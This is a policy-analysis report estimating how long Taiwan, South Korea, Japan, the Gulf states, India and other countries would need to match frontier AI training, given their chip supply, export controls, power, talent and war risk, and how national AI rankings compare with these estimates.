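The first difficulty is memory. Nvidia's output of 5.9 million chips a year is about 113,000 a week. If each chip had eight HBM stacks, as the B300 does, TSMC would need 0.9 million stacks a week. Once it had used the stacks already in Taiwan, it would depend on new deliveries from SK Hynix and Samsung. Micron has memory plants in Taiwan, but the government would have to seize those too, and Micron's share of the market is small.

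Packaged chips also need to go into servers with network equipment, cooling and power supplies. Taiwanese companies build many of the world's AI servers, but they do much of the final assembly in Mexico and the United States. Taiwan would have to expand its own assembly lines or change what those lines make while its trading partners were cutting it off.

Running the servers from two weeks of seized output would take eight data centres the size of the 100-megawatt one that Foxconn and Nvidia announced for Taiwan in 2025. Gas turbines could help power them, but Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel.

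Nvidia owns the designs and the software. TSMC already has the patterned plates for printing Nvidia's current chips, so it could keep making them for a while without new design work. Nvidia could still refuse to supply the next design, and it might be able to lock some of the chips remotely, as with any seized chips.

US law also reaches TSMC and its suppliers. Law in Action explains that Washington's foreign direct product rule lets it regulate goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the November 2026 rule extended that control by ending a procedure that let chip factories and packaging companies certify advanced chips for Chinese designers themselves, without a licence. If Taiwan seized American chips, Washington could cut off the American machines, parts and engineers that TSMC's factories need.

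The strongest deterrent to seizing Nvidia's chips is probably military dependence on the United States. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help against a Chinese attack. South Korea and Japan host US troops. A government that seized the chips would risk its security for a model that the United States already had.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea comes closest to making a complete AI chip. Samsung can make advanced logic and HBM and package them together, and a Korean start-up, Rebellions, has designed an AI chip for Samsung's factories. But Samsung has only a small share of AI logic production. If each percentage point of South Korea's 6% represented as much computing power as each point of Taiwan's 90%, South Korea would make about 1.5 million H100e in a year when Nvidia makes 23 million. That would exceed Huawei's output, but it would require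 a Korean design as good as Nvidia's. Nvidia's own designs would not help quickly, because engineers would have to rework them for Samsung's manufacturing process.

Samsung depends on Dutch lithography machines and Japanese chemicals. Japan used that dependence in 2019, when it tightened export controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed, including photoresists. The Korean factories kept running because Japan still issued some licences and the companies found other suppliers. This suggests a partial restriction would do little damage within a few months. A complete ban, which nobody has tried, might do much more.

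Japan, by contrast, has strong suppliers but no factory that makes leading-edge logic in volume. Rapidus, a company the government helped set up in 2022, aims to fill that gap. It made its first test transistors at the 2-nanometre generation in Hokkaido in 2025 and plans volume production in 2027. If it succeeds, Japan will be able to make advanced logic dies within a three-year breakout. Japan would still need HBM, a competitive AI chip design and enough working dies per wafer, and new factories usually take years to reach that yield.

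### What a joint effort could do

Together, the three countries could make almost every part of an AI chip. With Korean memory and Japanese chemicals, Taiwan's factories could in principle keep making Nvidia's existing designs for months after an American cut-off. A full year of production at the 2026 rate would yield 23 million H100e, nearly as many as the United States is projected to have working at the end of 2026. Running them would take about 21 GW of data centres, so electricity would limit the three countries far more than chip supply would.

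Such an alliance would have to withstand pressure from China as well as from the United States. ITIF's *Internal Value Chains Remain Dependent on China* (2026) finds that Taiwan's Inventec, Japan's Resonac and South Korea's LS Cable & System still rely on China for their supply chains even as they move production to America. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Chinese chokehold over critical raw materials and some intermediate goods, such as magnets. American chipmakers have a similar weakness, since China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026).

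The three governments would gain more by bargaining than by seizing chips. If they secured 5% of Nvidia's output in return for uninterrupted production, they would receive about 1.2 million H100e a year. South Korea may have the strongest position. Epoch AI reports that all three HBM suppliers have effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Major customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Withholding HBM would cut AI chip output as soon as packaging plants used up their stocks, much sooner than a halt to ASML's machine exports would.

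South Korea would also suffer badly from a dispute. Chips make up about half of its exports, according to Reuters' *Bank of Korea warns country's chip exports could fall*. The central bank estimates that even a slowdown in American AI spending could leave chip exports $50 billion to $100 billion below earlier forecasts.

### Model developers and national programmes

South Korea has the most active model developers of the three. MUFG counts nine notable South Korean language models, more than Europe has. South Korea also ranked third by first authors at NeurIPS 2025, while neither Japan nor Taiwan made the top ten.

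In August 2025, the South Korean government chose five teams to build large models from scratch, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to eliminate the weakest in stages. Naver Cloud lost its place in January 2026 after reviewers objected that its model reused part of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The requirement to build from scratch matters for a breakout because training a model gives a team more of the necessary experience than adapting someone else's.

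Chips for these teams should become easier to get. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and to Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. If all were B200s, they would equal about 600,000 H100e. If one project got half of them, South Korea could match the frontier in about two years (including three months of preparation) instead of eight years. But the deliveries will take several years, and most of the chips will belong to companies that want them for factories, cars and commercial services.

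Japan's programme is smaller. Since 2024, the economy ministry's GENIAC scheme has subsidised computing time for Japanese developers, and in late 2025 the government was preparing to spend about ¥1 trillion (roughly $6.5 billion) over five years on a domestic model with around a trillion parameters. At $40 billion a gigawatt, that sum would pay for about 160,000 H100e if none of it went on salaries or data.

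Japan also hosts the 15,000 B200s that Tencent arranged to use through a Japanese cloud company. They amount to 34,000 H100e, about a quarter of the stock assumed for the whole country. The Japanese government could end Tencent's access and take over the chips, which would shift that computing power from China to Japan.

Taiwan has the weakest AI developers of the three. Its state-funded TAIDE project adapted Meta's open-weight Llama models for local use, which requires far less computing power than training a new model. TSMC's engineers are among the best in the world at making chips, but training a model on 100,000 chips takes different skills.

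Developers in all three countries remain well behind the leaders. In Artificial Analysis's October 2026 tests, their models all scored below Mistral's Large 4, which trailed several Chinese models.

### How exposed the United States and China are

Epoch AI published an estimate in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate covers two shocks, a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of trade. It uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry.

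The tables can be used to count chips inside other products. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents of each dollar of sales on chips and 10 cents on electronics, and the electronics maker spends 20 cents of each dollar on chips. The car then contains 2 + (10 × 0.2) = 4 cents of chips per dollar, twice what the carmaker buys directly. Repeating the calculation through every supplier gives each industry's total dependence on chips, and adding up the industries gives a figure for the country.

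China's large electronics industry probably explains much of the difference, since it imports chips for phones, computers and other goods. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics used similar tables to estimate the effects of a possible war over Taiwan. According to The Columbian, it first estimated the loss to industries that use chips directly, such as electronics and vehicles, and then the effect on their suppliers, such as metal producers.

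Counting chips by value can understate the importance of a cheap chip, because a car without a $2 controller may be impossible to sell. Input-output tables also usually assume that each industry keeps using the same mix of inputs, which is reasonable for the first few months of a shock but too pessimistic once companies have found substitutes. Most importantly, the 2.7 figure measures damage to whole economies and can't be converted into breakout time.

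### How a war or blockade would change breakout times

Losing Taiwan would still hurt the United States more than China in AI computing power. The table repeats the earlier projection from January 2026 but assumes that Taiwan stops exporting chips on the first day. The United States receives no new chips. China loses the 580,000 H100e of imported and smuggled chips expected in 2026, but not the chips it makes itself. Chip figures are average working stocks in millions of H100e.

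| Horizon | US with Taiwan | US without Taiwan | China with Taiwan | China without Taiwan | US lead with Taiwan | US lead without Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14.4 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 times | 6.8 times |
| 1 year | 17.4 | 13.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 7.4 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 years | 38.8 | 12.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 11.4 times | 4.2 times |

Nothing changes over three months, but by the start of 2029 a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take the United States 37 days instead of four, and China about 74 days instead of 67. The American lead on that run would shrink from nine weeks to five.

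A cut-off in January 2027 would hardly change the estimated breakout times for the United States and China from that date. The United States could rely on chips it already had, and the estimates for China assume no Taiwanese chips after 2026. France, Germany and the UK would suffer more, because they depend almost entirely on new deliveries. South Korea and Japan would face similar waits of about eight years, unless Samsung could quickly expand its own production.

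South Korea and Japan would also be close to the fighting. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the Economist Intelligence Unit had named them and the Philippines as the countries most exposed to a war over Taiwan. Japan might join the war. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition for using its armed forces.

A blockade would do less lasting harm than a war, but it could stop Taiwan's factories without hitting them because the island depends on imported fuel. If a three-month blockade ended with half-finished wafers intact, the world would lose about three months of output, or 5.8 million H100e at Nvidia's 2026 rate. If the factories had to start again with empty lines, the five-month production lag would raise the loss to eight months, or 15 million H100e. Fox News points out that there is no strategic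 reserve of chips to replace the lost output.

A war could destroy Taiwan's chip factories or drive away their staff. Moving production elsewhere would take longer than most breakouts. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, expects the United States to account for only about 10% of world chip output by 2030. Chips made in America still go to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. If China captured the factories, it would still need foreign parts and Korean memory to run them.

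Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Vision of Humanity estimates that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion, with $1.6 trillion of that falling on China and Taiwan. Jacobs cites an industry forecast that losing Taiwanese chips would cut US output by 11%, or more than $3 trillion. That exceeds the entire blockade estimate, so the two can't both be right about a complete cut-off. The losses in all three estimates are large enough to deter China in peacetime. The Straits Times quotes a US intelligence assessment that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027.

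### What holds each state back

If Taiwan respects its customers' property, its main constraint is finished chips, because its factories work almost entirely for other countries. If it seized a few weeks of Nvidia's output, its main constraint would become sites with enough power, followed by people who have led a large training run. After the first few weeks, it would also need South Korea to keep supplying memory.

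Over the next year, South Korea is short of finished chips. Over the next three years, advanced logic and packaging matter most, because the country has memory chips and a growing group of developers. The chips Nvidia has promised would help more than any other single change.

Japan is short of chips over both periods. Rapidus could ease the shortage of logic dies towards the end of a three-year breakout, but Japan would then need HBM from South Korea or from Micron's plant in Hiroshima.

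## The Gulf states, India and other talent-rich states

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make the parts of AI chips but keep few finished ones, while the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia make none of the parts and buy finished chips with oil money. The two Gulf states have cheap energy and room for very large data centres, but they depend on American chips, operators and export licences, and few of their researchers have worked on a frontier model. India has millions of software engineers but few AI chips.

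### Running and planned capacity in the Gulf

The largest Gulf project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which would draw up to 5 GW. Its first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, with the first 200 MW due by the end of 2026. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) says that everything beyond that first gigawatt is still only planned and that it is unclear how far the first phase has progressed. But in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state AI company says the 200 MW are almost finished.

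According to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*, the research firm TrendForce estimated that 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 380,000 H100e at 3.8 H100e per chip. TrendForce counted only the servers' power. With cooling and other overheads included, 200 megawatts would run closer to 220,000 H100e. The estimates below use 300,000 H100e, midway between the two.

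Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, in 2025. The state oil company Aramco bought 49% of it on 1 November 2026 and the fund kept the rest, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain's agreements with Nvidia now cover about 27,000 more chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (October 2026). About 6,000 are B300s and the rest are Vera Rubins, Nvidia's next generation. The table assumes that a Vera Rubin chip is at least as powerful as a B300. Where no chip count is available, it assumes that a gigawatt runs 1.1 million H100e.

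| Project | Stage in late 2026 | Power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first part | Nearly finished | 200 MW | About 300,000 |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | Not yet running | 800 MW | 0.9 million |
| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus | On paper | 4 GW | 4.4 million |
| Humain's new B300s | Installation due to start | 14 MW | 23,000 |
| Humain's Vera Rubin chips | Planned from mid-2027, agreements not final | 70 MW | At least 80,000 |
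| Humain and DataVolt's site at Oxagon | Under construction, opening from late 2027 | 100 MW | 110,000 |
| Humain's goal for 2030 | Target | 3 GW | 3.3 million |

Far fewer chips are known to be working. Microsoft said in late 2025 that it had US permission to ship chips totaling about 26,000 H100e to the UAE. Humain's cloud was running on B300s by September 2026, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026), and The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that Humain had also put AMD chips into service. A rough guess for the two countries' combined capacity before Stargate opens is 100,000 H100e, compared with plans for almost nine million.

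Humain's nearer target of 1.7 GW in 2027, reported in EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), also looks ambitious. Its three dated projects in the table add up to about 184 MW, so its other agreements would have to supply about nine-tenths of the total.

Electricity is unlikely to hold back either country in a one-year breakout. Stargate's full gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres did in 2025, and the 5 GW campus would use as much as a quarter of the country's total consumption. But UAE state companies are building a solar and battery project that should supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres. State bodies there plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, so a data centre doesn't have to wait in a long queue of private projects as it would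 in the United States.

### What Washington allows

In July 2026, the US government made it much easier for the UAE to buy AI chips. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the rule, which lets three groups receive advanced chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies or contractors.
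- G42, the company building Stargate UAE, and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone who uses the chips has to be on the list, so G42 couldn't rent them to an unlisted customer without a licence. After April, G42 and Core42 will have to become US companies or apply for a new approval, which BIS aims to decide on within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials say G42 plans to become a US company, mostly owned by US investors. G42 would then keep receiving chips, but it would have to obey US orders directly, so an analyst should apply a larger control discount.

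Government agencies' access has no end date. The UAE's defence ministry could in principle buy chips and install them in its own buildings, so that no foreign company could lock them. But Nvidia would have to accept the order, and BIS could withdraw the permission quickly, since it issued the July rule without a public comment period.

Saudi Arabia still needs licences for US chips because no other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Washington has approved 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain, which expects to need 400,000 over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. However, Humain is a Saudi company that runs its own cloud, so the Saudi government could take control of Humain's chips more easily than the UAE could take control of Stargate,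 which OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate.

The next table estimates how long each state would need to match the frontier from January 2027. Matching the frontier means, as in the European estimates, a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP at 30% utilisation after three months of preparation. The estimates assume that every chip joins the run, because most would be at a few sites. The UAE estimate assumes that Stargate's first part is full by January and the rest arrives steadily over two years. The Saudi estimate assumes that all 35,000 approved chips are running at the start and that the Vera Rubin chips and Oxagon follow on schedule.

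| | Chips at the start (H100e) | With US consent | Without new US chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, all of Stargate's chips | 300,000 | 14 months | 24 months |
| UAE, G42's share only | 60,000 | 35 months | 9 years |
| Saudi Arabia | 133,000 | 26 months | 51 months |

The second row assumes that G42 owns a fifth of the chips, the share it was to receive under a preliminary US deal in 2025. The gap between the first two rows shows how much the UAE's timeline depends on seizing American companies' chips. If the UAE government took over the whole site but had no spare parts, and a tenth of the chips failed each year, it would take about 27 months instead of 24. This assumes that the operators couldn't disable the chips remotely.

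A host government might also copy a model instead of training one. If OpenAI ran its best models from Abu Dhabi, their weights would be on Emirati territory, though probably encrypted. But The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease more than six months after the war began.

### The Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 exposed Gulf data centres to drone strikes from a neighbour, a risk most American ones don't face. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Fires broke out, the authorities cut the power, and water from the firefighting did further damage. Six months later the Wall Street Journal found that Amazon's sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. In September Amazon told customers that it had run out of ways to recover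 data left in Bahrain, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). A single strike could therefore keep a site offline for most of a one-year breakout.

Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has been a target, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Iran's armed forces named the project in a video in April, and Iranian officials repeated threats against the region's data centres in October. The UAE's 24-month estimate includes a training run of about 21 months. If the site had a 20% chance each year of being disabled by a strike (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of that happening during the run would be about a third.

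The UAE is likely to replace most of the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, though the first phase is going ahead at the original site. Officials have also considered putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. Each extra site needs its own power connection, backup generators and cooling. Because the country is small, splitting training runs between sites linked by dedicated fibre should lose little efficiency, so the greater costs are probably construction and air defence.

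Investors have not left the Gulf. EnterpriseAM reports that construction has continued on more than $100 billion of large projects there without broad stoppages, although insurance has become much more expensive and some deliveries have been late. Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference after a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport in October killed at least 13 people. Losing a large site would also be expensive, since the Wall Street Journal puts the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion or more, including chips. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports a minister's estimate of over $30 billion for all 5 GW of that site, which can't include most of the chips. Reuters gives the same figure for the first gigawatt alone.

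### India's chips

India's government supports AI computing through the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in 2024 with about $1.2 billion over five years. The Mission mostly subsidizes start-ups and universities that rent chips from private companies. By late 2025 it had about 38,000 chips on offer, and in February 2026 the IT minister promised 20,000 more. The chips on offer include both weaker and newer models, but about 13,000 of the first 19,000 were H100s, so counting each chip as one H100e is a reasonable approximation.

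Private companies are adding larger clusters. In February, Yotta, an Indian data centre company that also supplies the Mission, announced a cluster of 20,736 B300s that it planned to open by August 2026. The cluster would equal about 79,000 H100e, more than the Mission has promised in total. Reliance, Google and Microsoft are also building data centres in India. No reliable national total exists, and the Mission's chips overlap with those of its suppliers, so the estimates here use 150,000 H100e, which could be wrong by a factor of two.

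Export controls do not currently stop India from buying more AI chips. The Hindustan Times article groups India with European countries and South Korea for US technology purchases, and BIS enforces its chip licence requirement only for other groups of countries and for companies with Chinese or similar parent companies. That could change. A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025, would have capped most countries at about 50,000 H100e until 2027, unless their companies won special approval.

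To match the frontier in nine months of training, India would need a cluster of about 700,000 H100e. The cluster would draw about 0.6 GW and cost about $32 billion, more than 25 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. If it took 24 months to build, the US average from approval to running chips, India would match the frontier after 33 months. If India built as fast as xAI built Colossus 2, it would take about 25 months. Under a cap of 50,000 H100e, India could import only a fourteenth of the chips the cluster needs. With no imports, and using half of its present chips for one project, it would need about seven years. Indian factories couldn't fill the gap, because the country's first large chip plant, which Tata is building in Gujarat, will make 28-nanometre and older chips.

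### India's engineers

India's technology industry employs more than five million people. Many of them write software, run cloud systems or maintain data centres for foreign companies, and a breakout project would need those skills. But India wasn't among the top ten countries by number of first authors at NeurIPS 2025. Many of the best Indian-born researchers work in the United States. Ashish Vaswani, the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, earned his first degree in India and then moved to California, where he co-founded an AI company.

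Indian developers have begun to train their own large models. In 2025 the IndiaAI Mission chose the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam to build a national model and gave it the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. Sarvam had built its previous model by adapting one of Mistral's, but in February 2026 it presented two that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The people who ran that training gained experience that no number of ordinary software engineers could replace. But 4,096 chips would take about 13 years to repeat Grok 4's estimated training run, so none of them has learned in India how to manage a run on 100,000 chips.

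In a three-year breakout, persuading Indian researchers abroad to return would help more than training new graduates. High salaries for a few hundred people would cost India much less than a cluster. But researchers who want to work at the frontier have little reason to move to a country where they would have a small fraction of their current employer's chips, so India would probably have to buy the chips first.

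### DeepSeek and the case for talent over chips

DeepSeek provides the best evidence that skilled people can make up for a shortage of chips. The company reported in December 2024 that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or less than two months, and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek's engineers did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and wrote their own low-level code to work around the H800's slow links between chips.

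An Abu Dhabi research institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, after training it on up to 4,096 older Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that Falcon 180B and DeepSeek's V3 each took between 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but V3, released 15 months later, was far stronger. General progress in methods explains part of the difference. If methods improve threefold each year, 15 months of progress is equivalent to using about four times as much compute. DeepSeek's own engineering probably explains much of the rest.

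However, the 2,048 chips were only those DeepSeek used for the final run. The $5.6 million also left out earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's report. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were H20s. On that estimate, DeepSeek had about 25,000 H100e, 12 times what the final run used. Its parent company, a hedge fund, had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the US controls began. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

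The IndiaAI Mission's pool is now larger than DeepSeek's fleet was then. At 30% utilisation, Sarvam's six-month allocation alone could have done about six times the computation of V3's final run. So a shortage of chips does not by itself explain why India had no equivalent of DeepSeek in 2024 or 2025. DeepSeek also owned all its chips and had a team that had spent years learning to use them, while India shared its chips among many projects.

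Passing the frontier is a different matter. Grok 4 took about 150 times as much compute as V3, and DeepSeek's own models still trail the best US ones, despite the company's skill and much larger fleet. The formula for combining inputs gives an idea of how much talent could do. Suppose a state has a tenth of the leader's chips, and compute has a weight of 67%. To match the leader's research speed, the state would need this many equally skilled staff:

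| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Staff needed, relative to the leader |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | No number would be enough |
| 1 (weighted product) | 107 times |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's main version) | 4.6 times |

Even at the most favourable value, a state would need several times as many experienced researchers as the leader has, and no state except the United States and China is close to that. Talent can plausibly make up for a two- or threefold shortage of chips, especially for a state copying a known model. India's shortage is about 170-fold, relative to the roughly 26 million H100e projected for the United States at the start of 2027.

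### Israel, Canada, Singapore and Russia

Israel may have the most relevant skills of the smaller states. Nvidia employs thousands of engineers there, many of them designing the equipment that links AI chips into large clusters. Israel doesn't have the UAE's new export status, but it is in another group of countries for which BIS doesn't enforce the chip licence requirement. Its national AI supercomputer, run by the cloud company Nebius, has about 4,000 B200s, or 9,000 H100e. Even with perfect staff, a state with that many chips would need nearly 60 years to match the frontier, so Israel's breakout time depends almost entirely on how much more computing power it could buy.

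Canada has leading researchers, plentiful hydroelectric power and a company, Cohere, that develops large language models. It could probably find staff and sites for a project more easily than India could. The government has set aside about C$2 billion for AI computing since 2024, which would pay for about 30,000 H100e at $50 billion a gigawatt. Canada's chips come from the United States, and it would struggle to pursue a breakout against the US government's wishes.

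Singapore has many AI researchers for its size but little land or spare power. The government limits new data centres, and in 2024 it planned for at least 300 megawatts more capacity. If all of that went to new AI chips, it would power about 330,000 H100e, enough to match the frontier in about 22 months. The November 2026 rule could delay some of those chips. Singapore's publicly funded SEA-LION language-model project has adapted foreign open-weight models, most recently Alibaba's Qwen. This is good experience for running a copied model but less useful for training a new one.

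Russia has capable engineers, and the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex both develop language models, but Western governments have blocked sales of advanced chips to the country since 2022. Smuggling has helped a little. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 servers of a type that holds eight advanced AI chips. If all the chips were H100s, they would total about 9,000 H100e and need six years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Russia might ask China for chips, but Huawei can't meet demand at home. For the next few years, Russia's quickest way to stronger AI is to download open-weight models or steal closed ones.

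### Joining Gulf money to foreign talent

A Gulf state could try to hire the people it lacks or ally with them. The UAE has trained models, including Jais and K2 Think, but none near the frontier. If an inexperienced team got only 15% utilisation out of Stargate's 300,000 H100e, the UAE would need 45 months instead of 24 to reach the frontier. An experienced partner could save it those 21 months, about as much as doubling its chips would.

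The Gulf states already have some links with talent-rich states. Humain agreed in 2026 to develop AI with Mistral, whose staff have trained large models from start to finish. G42 and the US chip designer Cerebras announced in February that they would install an 8-exaflop machine in India, which would equal about 8,000 H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. For a breakout within a year or two, a French or Canadian team would help a Gulf state more than an Indian team would, because it would include more people who have run large training jobs. Indian engineers could run the data centres, and Indians are already the largest group of foreign residents in the UAE.

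None of these partnerships would remove the need for American chips. France, Canada, India and the Gulf states all buy from the same few US designers, so Washington could stop deliveries to all of them at once. Over three years, South Korea might be a better partner for a Gulf state. It can already make most of an AI chip but needs a competitive design, and Gulf money could pay for that design and for extra production lines. But Samsung's factories use American equipment, so Washington could block that route too.

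## Checking an estimate against public AI rankings

India, the UAE and Singapore each rank in the top ten of at least one well-known comparison of national AI strength, but none has enough chips to match the frontier within a year. An analyst whose estimate disagrees this sharply with a ranking needs to check whether the estimate missed something the ranking measures, but it usually hasn't, because none of the four best-known rankings counts AI chips.

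### What the four rankings measure

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*). On each indicator, the country with the highest value gets 100 and the lowest gets 0. The tool takes a weighted average within each pillar and then across the pillars. For 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the UK 27.21. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. In that edition the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Aigazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*. Stanford HAI planned another update by the end of 2026.

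Tortoise Media, a British news company, started the Global AI Index and now publishes it under the name of its newspaper, the Observer. Taiwan News reports that a recent edition ranks 93 countries on 108 indicators of implementation, innovation and investment, but it does not give the weights. According to Security Informed (2024), the index combines each country's total capacity with its capacity relative to population and economic size, which helps small, rich states. An industry association, WITSA (2026), publishes a different ranking under the same name.

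For the consultancy Oxford Insights, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) score 195 countries on how far their governments can harness AI to benefit the public, using 69 indicators grouped into six pillars. The 2024 edition of the ranking weighted everything equally, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. The 2025 edition apparently does not, since a plain average of its six pillars would put Denmark fifth instead of 11th and China 12th instead of eighth.

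The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores 174 economies on how ready they are to adopt AI. Its *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The IMF advises against using the index for ranking, but news outlets rank countries with it. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* (2024) put China 31st and India 72nd.

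The table gives the leading places. The Stanford column uses 2023 data, and the IMF column stops at the five countries that CoinGeek listed.

| Place | Stanford | The Observer | Oxford Insights | IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | United States | Singapore |
| 2 | China | China | France | Denmark |
| 3 | UK | Singapore | UK | United States |
| 4 | India | UK | Netherlands | Netherlands |
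| 5 | UAE | South Korea | South Korea | Estonia |
| 6 | France | France | Germany | – |
| 7 | South Korea | Israel | Singapore | – |
| 8 | Germany | Canada | China | – |
| 9 | Japan | Germany | Australia | – |
| 10 | Singapore | UAE | Norway | – |

### Which indicators bear on breakout

Stanford publishes its weights, so a reader can work out how much of the score comes from inputs to a training run. Four senior members of the team chose weights separately, and the tool uses the median for each pillar and indicator.

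| Pillar | Weight | What it contains that bears on breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Notable models and, less directly, papers and patents |
| Economy | 22.9% | Investment, which can buy chips, but also start-up counts and hiring rates |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Supercomputers |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | Nothing |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Very little |
| Education | 5.7% | Very little, since it counts only degree programmes taught in English |
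| Public opinion | 5.7% | Nothing |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Nothing |

An indicator's share of the total is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight. Notable machine learning models make up 12.86% of a pillar that accounts for 28.57% of the total, so their share is 3.7%. Median internet download speed also has 3.7%, and the number of newly funded AI companies has 3.3%. Supercomputers, their combined speed, notable models and foundation models (large general-purpose models) add up to about 14%, less than the 17% for legislation, national strategies and public opinion.

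The supercomputer figures are a poor guide to AI chips. They come from the Top500 list, which leaves out most companies' AI data centres because operators join voluntarily and machines are ranked on 64-bit arithmetic. Fattorini and colleagues call infrastructure critical but lowered its weight because they had no figures on data centres.

The IMF index is less useful for this check. Its one measure of frontier research combines scientific papers and patents and makes up about 4% of the score, the same weight as the average tariff rate. Other indicators include fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the postal service. Two of the six pillars in the Oxford Insights index are relevant: AI infrastructure, and the development and diffusion of AI. The other four cover policy, governance, the use of AI in public services, and resilience to AI's effects.

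### Re-ranking six states

Stanford's narrower Innovation Index keeps research output, models, supercomputers and internet speed but leaves out investment, policy and public opinion. For 2023 it gives the United States 79.20 and China 53.08. India comes third and Japan rises from ninth to fourth, so the UK falls out of the top four.

Averaging only the two relevant Oxford Insights pillars moves China from eighth to second. Canada rises from 12th to fourth, and the Netherlands falls from fourth to 11th.

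The table compares these results with a rough score for chips and staff. The score is the weighted product, with two-thirds of the weight on chips and one-third on staff. The chip figures are estimated working stocks at the start of 2027, and the number of first authors at NeurIPS 2025 stands in for staff.

| State | Stanford rank (2023 data) | Oxford Insights rank | Oxford Insights rank, two pillars only | Chips and staff (United States = 1) |
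|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| China | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |
| South Korea | 7 | 5 | 9 | 0.015 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.015 |
| Germany | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0.014 |
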